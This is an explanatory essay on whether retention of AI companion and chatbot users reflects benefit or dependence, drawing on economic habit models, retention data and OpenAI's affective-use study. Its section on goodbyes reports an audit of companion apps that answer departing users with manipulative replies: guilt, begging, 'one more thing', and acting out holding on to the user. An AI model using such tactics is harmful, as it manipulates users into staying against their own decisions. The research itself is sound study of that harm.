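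A phone notification from a companion could well be such a cue. Suppose a user gets six a day. In her first month, each has a 5% chance of setting off a conversation that she would not have chosen, and after a year of heavy use the chance is 20%. Her unwanted conversations rise from about two a week to more than eight, though she values the companion no more or less than before. If she turns notifications off, the unwanted conversations should stop and the ones she wants should continue. A price rise would reduce the unwanted conversations much less, because a person who is ignoring her preferences is probably ignoring the price too.

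This account suggests that users can manage the problem without giving up the companion, for example by silencing their phones at dinner. It doesn't imply that every conversation that follows a notification is a mistake. Messages from friends also prompt people to talk when they hadn't planned to, and most are glad of it.

### Wanting without liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a related theory, first published in 1993, that dopamine systems in the brain produce "wanting" for drugs and other rewards but not the pleasure of having them. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time in some vulnerable people, so these people want the drug more and more without liking it any more.

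"Wanting" is in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it need not involve a conscious goal. It can make someone reach for her phone even if she would say that she doesn't especially want to talk. The article applies the distinction between wanting and liking to gambling, which involves no drug, and links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the evaluation of the outcome. For a companion user, wanting would be the urge she feels before opening the app, and liking would be how much she enjoys the conversation.

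Both theories predict that notifications will affect a heavy user more strongly over time. Bernheim and Rangel's premises imply that she will make mistakes more often, but not whether she will enjoy the conversations any less. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts that the gap between how strongly she is drawn to the chatbot and how much she enjoys it will widen, but only if she is susceptible. If the chatbot were like the good music in Stigler and Becker's example, her enjoyment would grow with her use.

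The evidence for sensitization comes mainly from drug research, and Robinson and Berridge treat its role in behavioural addictions as a possibility. Even if sensitization explains why some people use chatbots heavily, it may not explain every case. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses Reddit discussions to distinguish people absorbed in escapist role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who cannot stop asking questions, and suggests that the underlying mechanisms may differ.

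### When a company maximizes engagement

The models so far hold the product fixed, but companies adjust their products in response to what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the company wants to make its users happy but can only observe how long they stay.

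Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Applied to a companion, suppose that a conversation consists of ten-minute stretches. After each stretch there is a chance *q* that the user still has something to gain from continuing. There is also a chance *p*, which they call "moreishness", that the stretch appeals to her impulsive side, so that she carries on without thinking. If each useful stretch is worth *v* to her and she could get *W* from doing something else, then on average

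length of a conversation = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility of a conversation = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the conversation that does her good, and the second covers the rest, when she would rather be doing something else. Her considered side decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the whole conversation is worth having. The results for *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 are as follows.

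| Moreishness (*p*) | Average conversation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50 minutes | 1 |
| 0.8 | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 0.85 | She stops using it | 0 |

A company that tests different versions and keeps whichever produces the longest conversations will choose *p* = 0.8, where the companion is worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, she quits "cold turkey". Her use triples before she quits, and the company cannot tell from the length of her conversations that she is getting less from them, because a companion that had become more useful could produce the same increase.

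Engagement and welfare can also diverge for reasons other than moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can favour a product that takes longer to deliver less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A companion that needs an hour to give the comfort it could give in ten minutes has the same flaw. But if moreishness is low and everything on offer has similar value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, a 2024 paper with a different model, finds that a recommendation system that accounts for users' benefit can bring it close to the maximum while losing very little engagement.

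In this model, retention is a better indicator of wellbeing than time spent. The woman in the table stops coming back only when her conversations would leave her worse off, so her return shows that they don't, though not how much she gains. If users have different alternatives, those with the best ones leave first as moreishness rises. The company would then see longer conversations among fewer users, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating as a warning sign.

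This reassurance depends on her considered side deciding to open the app. A notification can bring her in without that decision, much as they say a video embedded in another website can. They also leave out habit formation, which can make opening the app the better choice tonight even for someone who would have been better off never starting.

### Which self should count

These models all give priority to the preferences people have when they plan. Kleinberg and colleagues treat considered preferences as the user's "actual" ones. Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by long-run preferences, but acknowledge that economists have largely ignored the question of which preferences to use.

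The woman's plan at breakfast isn't necessarily a better guide to what is good for her than her choice at eleven at night to continue a conversation she is enjoying. She wasn't lonely at breakfast, so she was badly placed to judge how much she would value company later. She may have planned to stop early only because other people find AI companions embarrassing. Plans can also be too strict. Someone who means to work every evening but keeps accepting dinner invitations has a self-control problem by the formal definition, yet the dinners may be the best part of her week. Present bias describes a disagreement between a person's preferences at two different times. Calling one set a bias and the other her true preferences is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

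Gruber and Köszegi offer a partial answer that doesn't require choosing between a person's selves at different times. They show that a small tax on a harmful habit makes a present-biased person better off at every moment, even by her preferences at that moment. Similarly, a companion user would lose almost nothing if a limit ended tonight's conversation two minutes early, because by then she was nearly indifferent about stopping. In return, she would have shorter conversations on all later evenings, which she wants even tonight. This argument supports a small limit, but taking away a whole hour that she values would have to be justified by some standard for judging her life as a whole.

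Suppose a user plans each morning to talk to her AI companion for one hour that evening, but always talks for two. She enjoys the second hour, but she is slightly tired the next day and no longer phones her sister.

One standard is reflective choice, or what the user would choose if she saw both the pleasure and the drawbacks clearly. If she would still choose one hour, only the second hour is overuse. But she might decide that her morning plan of one hour came from embarrassment and that two hours suits her. The standard is hard to apply because a year of conversations with the companion may have changed what she endorses, especially if she does much of her reflecting with it.

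Another standard is experienced wellbeing, which adds up how she feels over time. If the second hour raises her mood by 2 points on a ten-point scale during that hour, and the tiredness lowers it by 0.1 points over the next sixteen waking hours, she gains 2 point-hours and loses 1.6. The second hour is then good for her, whatever she planned. If the tiredness lowers her mood by 0.2 points instead, she loses 3.2 point-hours, and the second hour is bad for her. A mood rating taken as she closes the app would be the same in both cases.

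A third approach is to judge her life against a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. The lost phone calls count against the second hour even if she doesn't miss them, provided the companion is the reason they stopped. The judgment also depends on whether a bond with an AI counts as friendship. People who find this approach overbearing will question who decides what belongs on the list, and a user who has thought carefully about her own life has good reason to raise that objection.

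These standards can also agree. If she is housebound, has no sister to phone, sleeps well and would choose two hours on reflection, it is hard to find anything wrong with the second hour. If she feels driven to continue but no longer enjoys the conversation, the case for siding with the woman at eleven o'clock largely disappears, because it rested on her enjoyment.

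## Why the same retention curve fits both accounts

Applying any of these standards requires knowing more about a user's life than how often she opens the app. Two people can talk to a companion for the same number of minutes every day for years while one benefits and the other is harmed.

### Two users with the same log

The quadratic model can produce such a pair. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A period is a month, *x* is minutes of use a day, the chatbot is free, and η = −1, ζ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. Both users are fully inattentive to habit (α = 1), so each month they do whatever seems best given the habit they already have. Under the model of Allcott and colleagues, their use is then

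*x* = ξ + γ + 0.2*s*

User A finds the chatbot very appealing (ξ = 40), feels no temptation (γ = 0), and his past use has no effect on the rest of his life (φ = 0). User B finds it less appealing (ξ = 24), but she feels temptation (γ = 16) and her past use damages the rest of her life (φ = −12). In the table, someone who never started has a utility of zero.

| | Minutes a day, both users | A's utility | B's utility |
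|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Second month | 44 | 968 | 24 |
| Third month | 46.4 | 1,076 | −50 |
| Long run | 50 | 1,250 | −150 |

In the long run the habit stock equals daily use, so utility, again leaving out temptation, is −0.3*x*² + (ξ + φ)*x*. Without temptation, B would settle at 30 minutes a day, which gives her a utility of 90. Her best long-run level is 20 minutes. A's is about 67, but he settles below it because he ignores how today's conversation makes later ones more rewarding. Fifty minutes a day is therefore too much for B and too little for A.

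A's and B's logs match because use depends only on the sum ξ + γ, which is 40 for both. Any other split of the 40 would give the same log, and φ doesn't appear in the equation for use. If A and B planned ahead, φ would affect their choices, but a difference in ξ could still hide that effect, as it did for the shy man and the woman who lost touch with her friends.

Charging money doesn't distinguish A from B either, because both would cut back by the same amount if the company raised the price of a minute. A flat monthly fee doesn't distinguish them if they decide whether to pay in the same frame of mind in which they chat. With a long-standing habit, each would then value 50 minutes a day at 1,250 more than none. All of that is benefit for A, while B's total is made up of 450 in benefit and 800 in temptation.

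To measure temptation, Allcott and colleagues had to change something other than the price. They gave a random group of smartphone users a tool for setting their own time limits, and it cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. From this they estimated a temptation of $1.09 an hour, meaning that a charge of that size would have reduced people's use to what they would have chosen in advance. They needed this estimate to work out ξ. A tool that removed all temptation would cut B's use in the first month by 16 minutes a day and leave A's unchanged, but the result could not be used to estimate φ.

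A company with a thousand users like A would record the same retention as a company with a thousand users like B, under every definition of "active". This would hold even if holidays, illness and busy weeks kept some users away, as long as these interruptions were equally common in both groups.

### A rising return rate without any habit

Retention curves usually fall steeply at first and then flatten, because the share of remaining users who return each month goes up. This pattern can appear even when no individual user changes, so it doesn't show that the people who stay are becoming more attached.

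Suppose 1,000 people start using an AI companion. 100 of them always have a 95% chance of returning each month, and the other 900 always have a 50% chance. Anyone who misses a month never returns.

| Month | Left of the 100 | Left of the 900 | Total | Share of last month's users who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 450 | 545 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90 | 225 | 315 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 86 | 113 | 198 | 62.9% |
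| 4 | 81 | 56 | 138 | 69.5% |
| 5 | 77 | 28 | 106 | 76.6% |
| 6 | 74 | 14 | 88 | 83.0% |
| 7 | 70 | 7 | 77 | 87.8% |

The return rate climbs from 54.5% to 87.8% through survivor selection, although no one has formed a habit. The less committed users leave quickly, and by the seventh month nine in ten of those who remain come from the original 100 committed users. A thousand identical people whose chance of returning rose from 54.5% to 87.8% as they formed a habit would produce the same totals.

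Real customer records follow this pattern closely. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, analysed customers who renewed a contract once a year. Of 1,000 regular customers, 631 renewed the first time, a rate of 63%. At the twelfth opportunity 173 of the remaining 183 renewed, or 94.5%. The simplest model they consider treats each renewal as the toss of a coin whose bias differs between customers but never changes for any one of them. Averaged over everyone still present, the renewal rate at opportunity *t* is then

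*r*(*t*) = (*b* + *t* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + *t* − 1)

where *a* and *b* describe how the biases vary across customers. This rises with *t* whatever their values. Using only the first four renewals, Fader and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.764 and *b* at 1.296, which implies a rate of about 94% at the twelfth.

The coin model did less well for a group of high-end customers, whose renewal rate dipped in the second year before rising. Fader and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a customer's own chance of leaving can change over time. They found that when this chance changes, it is more likely to rise with tenure than to fall, even while the group's renewal rate is rising. Because each customer cancels only once, this conclusion depends partly on the mathematical form they assume for the differences between people. It is still a good reason not to read a flattening curve as growing loyalty,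 let alone growing dependence.

Selection can also distort comparisons of wellbeing. In the table's example, suppose the 100 committed users rate their lives at 7 out of 10, the other 900 rate theirs at 5, and nobody's rating changes. The average among current users still rises from 5.2 at the start to 6.8 in the seventh month, so the companion seems to have made people happier. If the committed users were instead the lonelier ones, the average would fall and the companion would seem to have done harm.

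### Habit or fixed differences

Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) gives the standard account of this problem. People who have done something before are more likely to do it again, and Heckman distinguishes two reasons. In true state dependence, doing it changed them, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't done it would now behave differently. In spurious state dependence, they were already more likely to do it, and their past behaviour only reflects that. Statisticians had met the same difficulty decades earlier, when they asked whether having an accident makes a person more likely to have another.

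Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. In the case of a chatbot, suppose each user draws a ball from their own urn every evening and opens the app if it is red. If the urns hold different mixtures that never change, users with more red balls will keep returning even though they have formed no habit. If everyone starts with the same mixture but each red ball drawn adds more red balls, each use makes later use more likely. Heckman also describes an urn whose contents are partly replaced at random after each draw, whatever the ball's colour. Bereavement might work like that. A grieving user might be likely to open the app every evening for half a year, until the loss gradually stopped affecting her use. Her use in March would predict her use in April, but only because she was grieving in both months.

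To tell these cases apart, researchers need histories long enough to compare each person with herself at different times instead of with other people. Daily logs work better for this than subscription records, which show a single cancellation per person. Heckman's own data covered married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made later work more likely, even after he allowed for differences between women, but methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

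Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Living with AI Companions* that people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start of the study were more likely to still be using chatbots about a year later. This could reflect a growing habit or a lasting difference between users.

Showing that the habit is real would answer only half the question, because A and B in the earlier example have equally strong true state dependence (ζ = 0.2 for both).

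### The test that made milk look addictive

Economists have tried to get further by looking for foresight in consumption records. In Becker and Murphy's theory, expecting to smoke next year gives a person more reason to smoke this year. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, turned this into a test. In its simplest form, the equation they estimated is

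*c*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*c*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*c*(*t* + 1) + *b*₃*p*(*t*)

where *c* is consumption and *p* is price. A positive *b*₁ points to habit, because past smoking raises present smoking. A positive *b*₂ points to foresight. If the theory is right, *b*₂ divided by *b*₁ also gives the weight that smokers put on next year relative to this one.

Becker and colleagues studied cigarette sales and prices in American states from 1955 to 1985. This year's smoking also affects next year's, so a correlation between the two would not show which affected the other. They therefore used past and future prices and taxes to isolate changes in consumption that had outside causes. Both past and future consumption affected current consumption, as the theory predicts, and a lasting price change had almost twice the effect in the long run as in the short run.

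When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the exercise with data up to 1997, they got a similar pattern, with *b*₂ about a third of *b*₁. Taken literally, this means smokers gave next year only a third of the weight they gave this year, which is strange for people assumed to plan ahead. Gruber and Köszegi also noted that smokers could rarely have known future prices. Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislators passed only 8 at least a year before they took effect. Once Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend in smoking, the evidence that future prices mattered disappeared, so they turned to tax increases that states had already announced.

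*An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to goods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

The method gives misleading results when consumption changes slowly for ordinary reasons. Suppose a companion user never thinks about the future, and her minutes each month differ from her usual level by 0.9 times last month's difference, plus random variation. If a researcher predicts her use in one month from the months on either side, both coefficients are 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. She appears to have a strong habit and to care about next month exactly as much as this one, but April's use helps predict March's only because whatever affected her in March hadn't worn off by April.

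Auld and Grootendorst showed with simulated data that using prices to isolate outside changes often fails to remove this error, though in theory it should. False signs of addiction were likely when consumption was highly persistent, or when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that records of total consumption over time often can't be used to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

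The method has since improved. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, argue that the problem is the equation, which allows not only the behavior of Becker and Murphy's consumer but also endless other paths on which consumption eventually explodes. They use an equation for the stable path alone, which predicts present consumption from past consumption and past, present and future prices. When they apply it to the same Canadian data that Auld and Grootendorst used, milk, eggs and oranges no longer appear addictive, but cigarettes still do.

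The corrected test detects foresight better, but foresight is compatible with retention indicating either wellbeing or dependence. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that no sharp test of this kind separates present-biased smokers from people who stick to their plans. The test is also hard to use on chatbots, because an extra hour costs nothing more under a flat monthly subscription.

### Whether harmed users leave sooner

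Retention could still be informative if the people a companion harms tend to leave before the people it helps, and there is a reasonable case that they do. Coming back week after week for three years looks more like a decision than continuing to type on impulse at midnight does. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's considered side decides whether to visit.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method for estimating how much users benefit from a platform. In its model, every visit raises the chance of later visits through a strong impulsive effect that fades quickly and an effect of real usefulness that fades slowly. If the impulsive effect halves every day and the useful one every thirty days, then after two weeks the impulsive effect is almost gone and 72% of the useful one remains. So a user who returns after two weeks away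 is probably returning because the earlier visits did her good. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. In simulations, recommendations based on their estimates served users much better than recommendations that maximized engagement.

The method assumes that impulses fade faster than benefits. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, where a person's presence on the platform may have little to do with her experience there. That exclusion matters for companions because User B feels the same temptation every month, and her habit carries over from one month to the next. If the method treats every lasting attraction as usefulness, it will count User B's as a benefit.

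How much an observer can learn from retention depends on how much the leaving rates of helped and harmed users differ. In each of these three hypothetical cases, a companion helps half of its new users and harms the other half.

| | Monthly return, helped | Monthly return, harmed | Still using after a year | Share of those who were helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users leave sooner | 95% | 85% | 34% | 79% |
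| Both leave at the same rate | 95% | 95% | 54% | 50% |
| Helped users leave sooner | 90% | 95% | 41% | 34% |

In the first case, continued use is decent evidence of benefit, but this product also has the lowest retention. An investor comparing the three would prefer the second, where a user who has stayed for a year is no more likely to have benefited than one who has just signed up. The third case could arise if people used the companion to get through a bad period and stopped when they felt better.

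Harmed users will leave sooner only if they notice the harm and trace it to the chatbot. A woman who sees her friends a little less each month may never do so. In Orphanides and Zervos's model, prone users already have a habit by the time they discover that they are prone. Harmed users also need a better alternative. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return to a service out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. If a companion has gradually replaced a user's friends, she will have the worst alternatives when she most needs them.

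Leaving must also be better than staying soon enough for her to act on it, and a harmful habit can prevent this. Suppose B stops completely after years of using the companion for 50 minutes a day. Her habit stock only halves each month, so it continues to damage the rest of her life, and she no longer has the conversations to offset that damage.

| Month after the decision | Utility if she stays | Utility if she leaves |
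|---|---|---|
| 1 | −150 | −600 |
| 2 | −150 | −300 |
| 3 | −150 | −150 |
| 4 | −150 | −75 |
| 5 | −150 | −38 |

For the first two months after leaving, she is worse off than if she had stayed, and the later benefits don't make up for those months until the eighth. A patient person would accept this, but someone who gives extra weight to the present, or who assumes that life without the chatbot will always be like the first month, would not.

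After a failed attempt to leave, she could even conclude that the companion is good for her. If she returns after one month, her utility jumps from −600 to about −8, higher than it had been for a long time, because the month away reduced her habit stock. It then falls back towards −150. She could truthfully report that she felt terrible without her companion and much better as soon as she returned.

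Difficulty leaving is not itself a sign of harm, though. A would lose more than B in the first month, falling from 1,250 to zero, so difficulty leaving keeps both helped and harmed users. This makes retention weaker evidence, because harmed users stay when they would otherwise have left.

### When few people stay

The reverse inference, that low retention means a product doesn't create dependence, has a similar flaw. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot and others to play word games, then asked four weeks after the study ended whether they had continued. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered, 14 had, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. The study concluded that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games.

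That is a fair description of the typical participant, and it counts against the idea that most people who try companions become dependent on them. But six of the 14 were still using the chatbot at follow-up, and the comparison doesn't show why. All six might have found it helpful, or some might already have wanted to stop.

A product can lose nearly all its users and still create dependence in a large share of those who remain. If 50 of 1,000 new users remain after a year and 30 of those 50 are dependent, retention is only 5%, and dependence affects 3% of the people who started but 60% of the long-run users.

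## What companies' usage records show and how product design moves them

Most AI apps lose the great majority of their paying users within a year. RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers, followed more than 50 million subscriptions that began between July 2024 and June 2025, across 3,519 AI apps. The table gives the share still running after a year.

| Plan | AI apps | Other apps | Best-retaining 30% of AI apps |
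|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 21.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Monthly | 6.1% | 9.5% | 10.9% |

A subscription counted as retained if it renewed once on an annual plan or twelve times on a monthly one, and anyone who switched plans counted as lost. Some of the annual subscribers may have forgotten to cancel. RevenueCat has an interest in developers worrying about churn, and it also advises them on reducing it. The AI apps it covers range from fitness coaches to video editors, and it gives no separate rate for companions.

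Seven-day free trials were 12.7 percentage points more common among the best-retaining apps than among the worst. RevenueCat warns that such patterns don't prove causation. A trial can raise the retention rate without keeping anyone longer, because people who lose interest during it never become paying subscribers and so aren't counted. Measuring from month 3 instead of month 0 also leaves out people who lose interest early.

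Heavy users of assistant chatbots seem much less likely to quit than light users. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief written for investors, tracks American use of apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. About 68% of high-frequency users remained so the following month, and almost none stopped altogether. About half of low-frequency users stopped in any given month.

Apptopia infers that heavy users "almost never leave" and compares them to a "locked-in subscriber base", a phrase that could describe dependence as well as loyalty. This inference goes beyond its one-month figures. If every heavy user had a 68% chance of staying a heavy user each month, only about 1% would stay one for twelve months in a row. The true share is probably higher, because some users are steadier than others. The brief doesn't give that share or define "high-frequency".

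Longer records exist for software developers. Aubakirova's *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Almost 35% of those who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its launch month were still using it five months later. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the figure was about 40% after four months. By comparison, *State of Consumer AI 2025* (a16z, 2025) reports retention above 30% for top consumer apps after only 30 days. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, published both articles.

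Aubakirova argues that the first users stayed because the model solved a difficult problem that no earlier model could. She adds that they then built workflows, businesses and "mental habits" around the model, which made it hard to leave. Solving the problem benefits users, but the difficulty of leaving could keep them there after a better model had come out.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of users who joined at the same time become more active over time, and attributes this to better models and newly discovered uses. Habit formation would also make them more active. If the averages include only people who still use ChatGPT, they could also rise because less active users quit.

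Reliable long-run figures for companion apps are hard to find. According to the trade site DatingNews, a 2026 study by the market research firm Sensor Tower found that companion apps retain new users less well than dating apps, but the article gives no percentages. The article reports that Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in 2026, apparently over the same quarter. Total hours can rise because more people try the apps, even if users leave as quickly as before.

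Sensor Tower also points out that people leave a dating app after a successful match, while an AI companion offers a relationship that continues on the app. A dating app's retention could therefore fall when more of its users find a match.

### OpenAI's study of its heaviest users

Billing and login records don't show what people talk about. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of emotional use in the conversations themselves. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

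The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT aloud. Its "power users" were people who, on at least one day, ranked among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages. A random sample of voice users served as controls. To protect privacy, a language model classified the transcripts and no employee read them. It checked for 25 signs, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. This produced about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. (In an earlier version, Phang and colleagues put the number of conversations at over 4 million in the abstract and over 3 million in the text.)

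Power users showed more of these signs than controls, but a small minority accounted for most of them. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most showed any given sign in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

Most people who talked to ChatGPT a great deal were not using it as a companion, but they may still have been dependent on it. The classifiers detected emotional language, so they would not flag a translator who can no longer write a good draft without help.

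Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave similar answers, but power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its personality changed. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

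For about 400 people, the team could compare survey answers with conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. The classifiers therefore seem to detect something real, but that may be attachment rather than dependence. They would count a conversation in which someone seeks support and gets it the same as one in which she seeks it for the tenth time that day and feels no better.

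The most informative result for long-run use comes from tracking power users for about three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell for most and rose for a small group. This is some evidence, though not strong, that heavy use doesn't usually become more emotional over time. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some decline was likely anyway. Phang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the rises came from the chatbot or from events in people's lives.

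The analysis linked very high use to more self-reported signs of dependence, as did a four-week trial run alongside it. Neither result shows whether high use leads to dependence or the reverse.

### Later measures of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, Platformer reported. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers everyone who used ChatGPT that week, including people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet or a recipe, so the share among people who have confided in it for a year could be far higher.

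OpenAI also began to score its models' replies for emotional reliance, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists as a category of disallowed content, along with hate and self-harm. On a scale where 1 is best, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976.

The improvement is large, but the lower score belongs to GPT-5 as launched in August, which OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already credited with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The score doesn't necessarily contradict that claim, because OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company designed the new tests to be hard and that error rates on them don't represent ordinary conversations. The scores are based only on the model's responses, so OpenAI would have to measure users to find out whether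 they became less dependent after October.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched conversations with three chatbots for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A companion app can therefore often detect when a user has decided to stop.

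De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
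| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and it drops to 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others were implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and acting out holding on to the user.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to establish that the business model explains the difference, but Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The audit didn't determine what caused the manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues say they could come from developers' instructions, optimization or a side effect of training. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some characters may be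 clingy because users wrote them that way.

To measure the effect on people, the team built a companion called Jessie and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered each person with one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it (last column of the table).

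| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose by up to 14 times. That figure is for messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The biggest increase in time was about 82 seconds.

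The participants also rated how they had felt just after the reply. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people complaining and then leaving. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". Guilt explained none of the increase, though 15 minutes with a companion may be too short to make anyone feel guilty about leaving. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years might react differently.

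In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely. One person, whose companion had acted out physically holding on to them, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

A further experiment with 1,160 people repeated the "one more thing" reply. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, describes the finding as people staying longer without enjoying it more. But participants rated whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun, so some may have enjoyed the extra minute more than they expected, and others less.

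De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing the "one more thing" tactic. Participants in the experiment with the imaginary app rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit, whereas begging and grabbing did. A company that compared these replies by time spent and cancellations would probably keep "one more thing" and drop the other two, even if no one intended to manipulate users.

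These experiments show that a single sentence can increase use without making the conversation seem more enjoyable. They don't show that it can increase retention, since nobody checked whether people came back a week or a year later. Needy replies could even reduce it. This fits the theoretical case for trusting return visits more than time spent.

### When retention is the target

Companies have other ways to bring people back. RevenueCat advises developers to build outputs that improve as the app learns about the subscriber, work that accumulates over time, and triggers such as widgets and reminders. For a companion, the first two would mean memory and a shared history, which can improve conversations but also give users more to lose by leaving. Reminders bring users back without improving the conversation.

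Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, argue that companion companies sell continuity. Users pay to keep a relationship going, and some apps charge extra for better memory, so the companies earn money from users' reliance. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used companions for four months to five years and found that those who recognised risks kept using their companions and tried to manage the risks themselves. Long-term users may therefore see harm in their use, though they may have decided that the benefit is worth it.

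Suppose a company tests two changes to a companion. One helps it remember what users care about, and the other has it message them every evening to say that it misses them. If each change raises the share of users who return every month from 90% to 92%, each raises retention after a year from 28% to 37%.

How much a rise in retention reveals about benefit depends on which kind of change is more common. Let *V*ᵦ be the variance in retention between versions of a product that comes from differences in benefit, and *V*ₚ the variance that comes from pull without benefit. If the two are independent and both roughly follow a bell curve, then on average

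share of a retention gain due to benefit = *V*ᵦ / (*V*ᵦ + *V*ₚ)

If a version retains 10 percentage points more users than average, about 8 of those points come from benefit when *V*ₚ is a quarter of *V*ᵦ, but only 2.5 do when *V*ₚ is three times *V*ᵦ. A company that ignores retention has little reason to look for ways to pull people back, so its *V*ₚ should be small. A company that tests hundreds of versions and keeps those with the highest retention will find such ways even if it isn't looking for them. Retention is therefore weaker evidence of benefit the more a company works to raise it.

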